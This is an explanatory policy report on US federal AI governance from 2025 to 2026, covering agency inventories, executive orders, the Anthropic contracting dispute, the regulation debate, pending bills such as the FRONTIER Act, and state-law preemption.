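Agencies have interpreted the test for high-impact AI differently, sometimes within the same department. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses from the high-impact category when AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, also part of the Department of Homeland Security, kept uses in the category while noting that AI was not the sole basis. A low count of high-impact uses may therefore reflect how an agency interprets the rule more than how risky its AI is.

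More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses that agencies had already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped a test or an appeal process. Most agencies also prepared their inventories before the April 3 deadline, and several added details or removed high-impact labels around that date. Still, Congress and the public cannot use a blank entry to check whether a safeguard exists, and some information has disappeared. Friedler said the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024.

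### Later conditions on suppliers

In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04 under E.O. 14319, telling agencies to write the order's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts for large language models. Brookings argued that building a truly neutral model is difficult, if not impossible, and urged OMB and GSA to apply the order evenly to avoid replacing one political bias with another.

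The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), In Focus IF13217, covers President Trump's directive of February 27, 2026, that agencies stop using technology from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had sought to keep the Defense Department from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. GSA removed Anthropic from its government-wide contracts, then restored it after a federal judge temporarily blocked the directive on March 26. The Defense Department can still remove the company's products from its own systems, because on September 25 an appeals court upheld one of the department's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

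CRS suggests that Congress ask how difficult and costly it is for agencies to switch AI models. M-25-22's terms on vendor lock-in should lower that cost, but they do not cover national security systems, and many contracts in force in February 2026 would have predated them. The memorandum's preference for American AI also did not protect an American supplier that had fallen out with the administration.

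## The choices CRS set out for Congress

Congress had enacted few AI laws and none that regulated the technology broadly, so a new President could change most of the policy that Harris described for CRS.

Congress can make such policy last by writing it into law. President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in 2019, and Congress codified it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Harris called arguably the most expansive AI law. The act also created a White House office, an interagency committee and an advisory committee. But it deals with research and coordination and doesn't tell companies what they may build or sell.

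In 2023 and 2024, a Senate working group held nine closed-door forums on AI and published a policy roadmap, and a House task force produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force favored an incremental approach in which existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors.

### The arguments over broad regulation

Supporters of broad federal regulation argue that it would give AI developers legal certainty. Opponents reply that good rules are hard to write for a technology that has so many uses and changes so fast. Harris's account of Europe contains evidence for both sides. Developers there can follow one AI Act instead of separate national laws, but Meta and Apple reportedly held back some products, citing "regulatory uncertainties" over the act and related rules. A broad law may bring certainty only after regulators have settled the details, and most of the EU act's provisions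 had not yet taken effect when Harris wrote.

Supporters also expect regulation to increase public trust in AI and so help innovation. Harris records no direct objection to this premise, and little evidence for it beyond a suggestion that European developers could advertise their compliance. Opponents instead question the need for new rules, because agencies can already use existing law against many of the harms. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not need an AI law when it accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of using facial recognition unfairly on its customers. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years.

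The first argument against regulation is that the AI industry already regulates itself, but some companies have asked for regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed independent audits and a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy. These requests weaken the argument, though companies may have their own reasons for making them. Some analysts feared that licensing would keep startups and open-source developers out of the market. Harris also cites experts who warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety, which would give companies little reason to restrain themselves.

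Opponents also say that regulation would slow innovation, especially at small companies with little money for compliance. But without federal regulation, states pass their own laws, and small companies find it hardest to follow them all. Congress could regulate only large companies, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from the previous Congress, would have done. Critics of that approach objected that small companies may also sell risky products to many customers, including state and local governments. Harris mentions the alternative of applying the same rules to all companies and giving smaller ones technical or financial help.

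One argument against new AI rules is that they could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Harris quotes a Stanford finding that the United States still produced the top AI models but that China was closing the gap. However, China has many AI regulations, including rules on deepfakes and public chatbots, and startups such as DeepSeek have still succeeded there. Harris suggests that state investment might be offsetting the burden. She also lists research funding, worker training and infrastructure among the factors in competitiveness. China's example therefore weakens the claim that regulation alone determines which country leads, though it doesn't show that regulation places no burden on companies.

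Other analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation false and prefer targeted, flexible rules suited to each technology and use. The evidence in R48555 mostly supports this view, since both camps claim to be helping innovation and the effects depend heavily on how governments write and apply the rules. Congress would still have to make the hard decisions about which systems need rules, who should enforce them and who should pay for compliance.

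### From safety to security

Harris wrote that policymakers might frame AI policy around safety, security or innovation, or combine these aims. A safety policy is meant to prevent AI from harming people, while a security policy, as CRS uses the term, protects AI from threats such as cyberattacks. An innovation policy is meant to speed up development and may rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

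Harris wrote that the government's focus appeared to be moving from safety under Biden to security under Trump, but her evidence was thin. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had reportedly removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills listed in its agreements with scientific partners. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but that is weak evidence about American policy. Harris also quoted OMB's April 2025 instruction to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", which is evidence against such a shift.

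A year later, Jaikaran and colleagues explained E.O. 14409 in IF13268 for the Congressional Research Service. In that order, President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. CRS described this as a 30-day window, but 30 days is the maximum. Under Section 3(c) of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

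The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It called for strengthening the defenses of federal computer systems and prioritizing the prosecution of people who use AI for hacking.

Jaikaran and colleagues wrote that certain tasks resembled those in E.O. 14110 but did not say which. The clearest parallel is that both Presidents wanted the government to learn about powerful models. Biden required companies to report models based on the computing power used to train them, while Trump asked for voluntary access to models based on what they can do in cyber operations. Trump's test is better targeted because computing power is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but developers can refuse to take part under his approach.

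CRS called that possibility a gap in coverage. It also warned that the criteria for covered models might be too narrow and the review too short to find the risks. Trump's order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Federal systems that held sensitive details about models and cyber threats could also become targets.

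CRS suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government's approach was therefore less voluntary in practice than the order suggests.

CRS's distinction between safety and security does not fully match the order. In R48555, Harris quoted an international standard under which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. By that definition, checking whether a model could help someone disable a hospital's computers is safety work, though CRS discusses it as security. Biden's order had also covered weapons risks. The change looks more like a narrowing that dropped concerns such as bias but kept risks to national security. Alignment also remained a concern in a national security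 memorandum of June 5, 2026, in which Trump called for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

### The main options and their bills

Harris illustrated most of her options with bills. A bill expires at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced, so many of her examples had expired in January 2025, five months before she published the report. Only four of the bills she discussed among the options were before the sitting Congress, and they will expire in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

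**Existing agency powers.** Congress could leave AI to agencies that already regulate business. In April 2023, officials from four agencies, including the FTC, said their powers applied to automated systems. This option would place no new burden on developers, but it would leave states to write their own laws. Enforcement priorities could also change with the President, so it would do little to make policy more stable.

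The extent of these powers is unclear. In 2020, OMB told agencies to list their legal authority over AI and any rules they planned, but few appear to have published full answers. Harris suggested that Congress could ask the agencies again or have GAO investigate. It could also require a joint framework that sets out each agency's responsibilities, like the one the government has used for biotechnology since 1986.

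Congress could write existing programs into law. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178) would have done this for the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 to develop guidelines and tests for AI risks. The bill expired when the previous Congress ended. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Writing the institute into law would have made such a change harder without Congress.

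In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would codify existing federal AI programs, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted AI Act (S. 1633) would have NIST and the Department of Energy set up testbeds for developing ways to measure AI systems. The two agencies would work with a new group drawn from government and the private sector. The bill covers AI systems that federal agencies use, so it would help the government as a customer without directly regulating private AI.

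**Regulatory sandboxes.** In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test new products under close supervision, with protection from legal risk under certain rules. Bills in the previous Congress would have created sandboxes at financial regulators or a general one at OMB. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, revived the general version in September 2025 with the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal regulations. Sandboxes suit the administration's aim of removing barriers, but their value to the public depends on which rules the government waives and how closely it supervises the tests.

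H.R. 2385 would give the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource a permanent basis in law. The bill's supporters expect wider access to research tools to increase innovation and competition. The program began under Biden and Trump's Action Plan included it, which should have made this one of the easier bills to pass. But none of the three bills, H.R. 2385, S. 1633 and S. 2750, is known to have become law by December 2026. Disagreement over regulation can't fully explain that, because two of them would mainly support research and testing.

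Other bills would place duties on companies. S. 1396 would require information about the origin of AI-generated content, and S. 232 would ban pricing algorithms that can help companies collude. In the previous Congress, S. 3312 would have required reports from companies that develop or use high-impact AI. Harris noted that rules aimed at a particular technology can make accountability more precise but may become outdated quickly. Rules aimed at a use, such as deciding who gets a loan, avoid some of the difficulty of defining AI.

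In June 2025, Harris wrote that many AI bills relied on voluntary guidelines and companies' own evaluations. Stronger proposals followed. IF13268 mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and colleagues from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

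The FRONTIER Act would link a developer's duties to its size and research spending. This answers the objection that regulation hurts startups, but critics could object that a small developer could also build a dangerous model. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

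### State laws and preemption

States moved faster than Congress on AI. Harris reported that by late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills that mentioned AI in that year's sessions. California had already passed laws requiring developers to mark AI-generated content and disclose their training data, and Colorado had passed a broad consumer protection law. Congress can preempt such laws because, under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

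In May 2025, a House committee proposed that for ten years no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. The committee was due to consider the text three weeks before Harris published R48555. Her discussion of state laws covers the general argument about a patchwork of such laws but does not mention the proposal that made it urgent.

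Supporters said the moratorium would prevent legal fragmentation and give Congress time to write a national framework (Gundani, 2025, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). The Senate version made it a "temporary pause" that states would have to accept to get money from a federal infrastructure fund, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

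That November, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering the annual defense bill as another way to pass preemption, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for a think tank that opposes the idea. Congress left preemption out of that bill too.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In E.O. 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and explain when a state could lose certain federal broadband funds because of them. Trump also asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to consider how federal rules might override state ones.

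The order cannot preempt state law by itself, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Preemption must rest on the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized, and companies must keep following a state's AI law until a court strikes it down. The firm also saw problems with the administration's likely arguments. Trump acknowledged in the order that no national standard exists, which makes it hard to claim that state laws conflict with one. The Supreme Court has held that a state law is not invalid just because it affects other states. Courts and regulators have not traditionally treated the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices as a reason to preempt state law.

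Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law preempting state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state purchasing. In March 2026 the administration issued its National Policy Framework for AI, which includes recommendations to Congress. In IF13268, CRS mentions the framework only once, when discussing congressional oversight of the security of advanced AI, and does not address preemption. Neither the framework nor the order can override state law without legislation.

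Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would preempt state AI laws for three years instead of ten, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but their bill would set national standards for audits and incident reports. The bill offers more than the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing their laws before Congress had written any of its own.

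### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Pressure on Congress grew in September 2026, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Members had introduced dozens of other bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

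Democrats are set to take control of both chambers of Congress in January after the elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the candidates for Senate majority leader in a November 19 letter that the chamber was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He called for independent evaluation of AI systems and rules to hold companies accountable. He also asked colleagues to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed the next day, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move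 quickly* (2026).

Bills on subjects from copyright to "kill switches" remained in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The magazine cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Congress would still have to choose which guardrails to adopt, and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI goes much further than the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

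Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in January. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, so a bill would need Republican support. It would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump opened E.O. 14409 by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and it is unclear whether he would consider mandatory audits overly burdensome.
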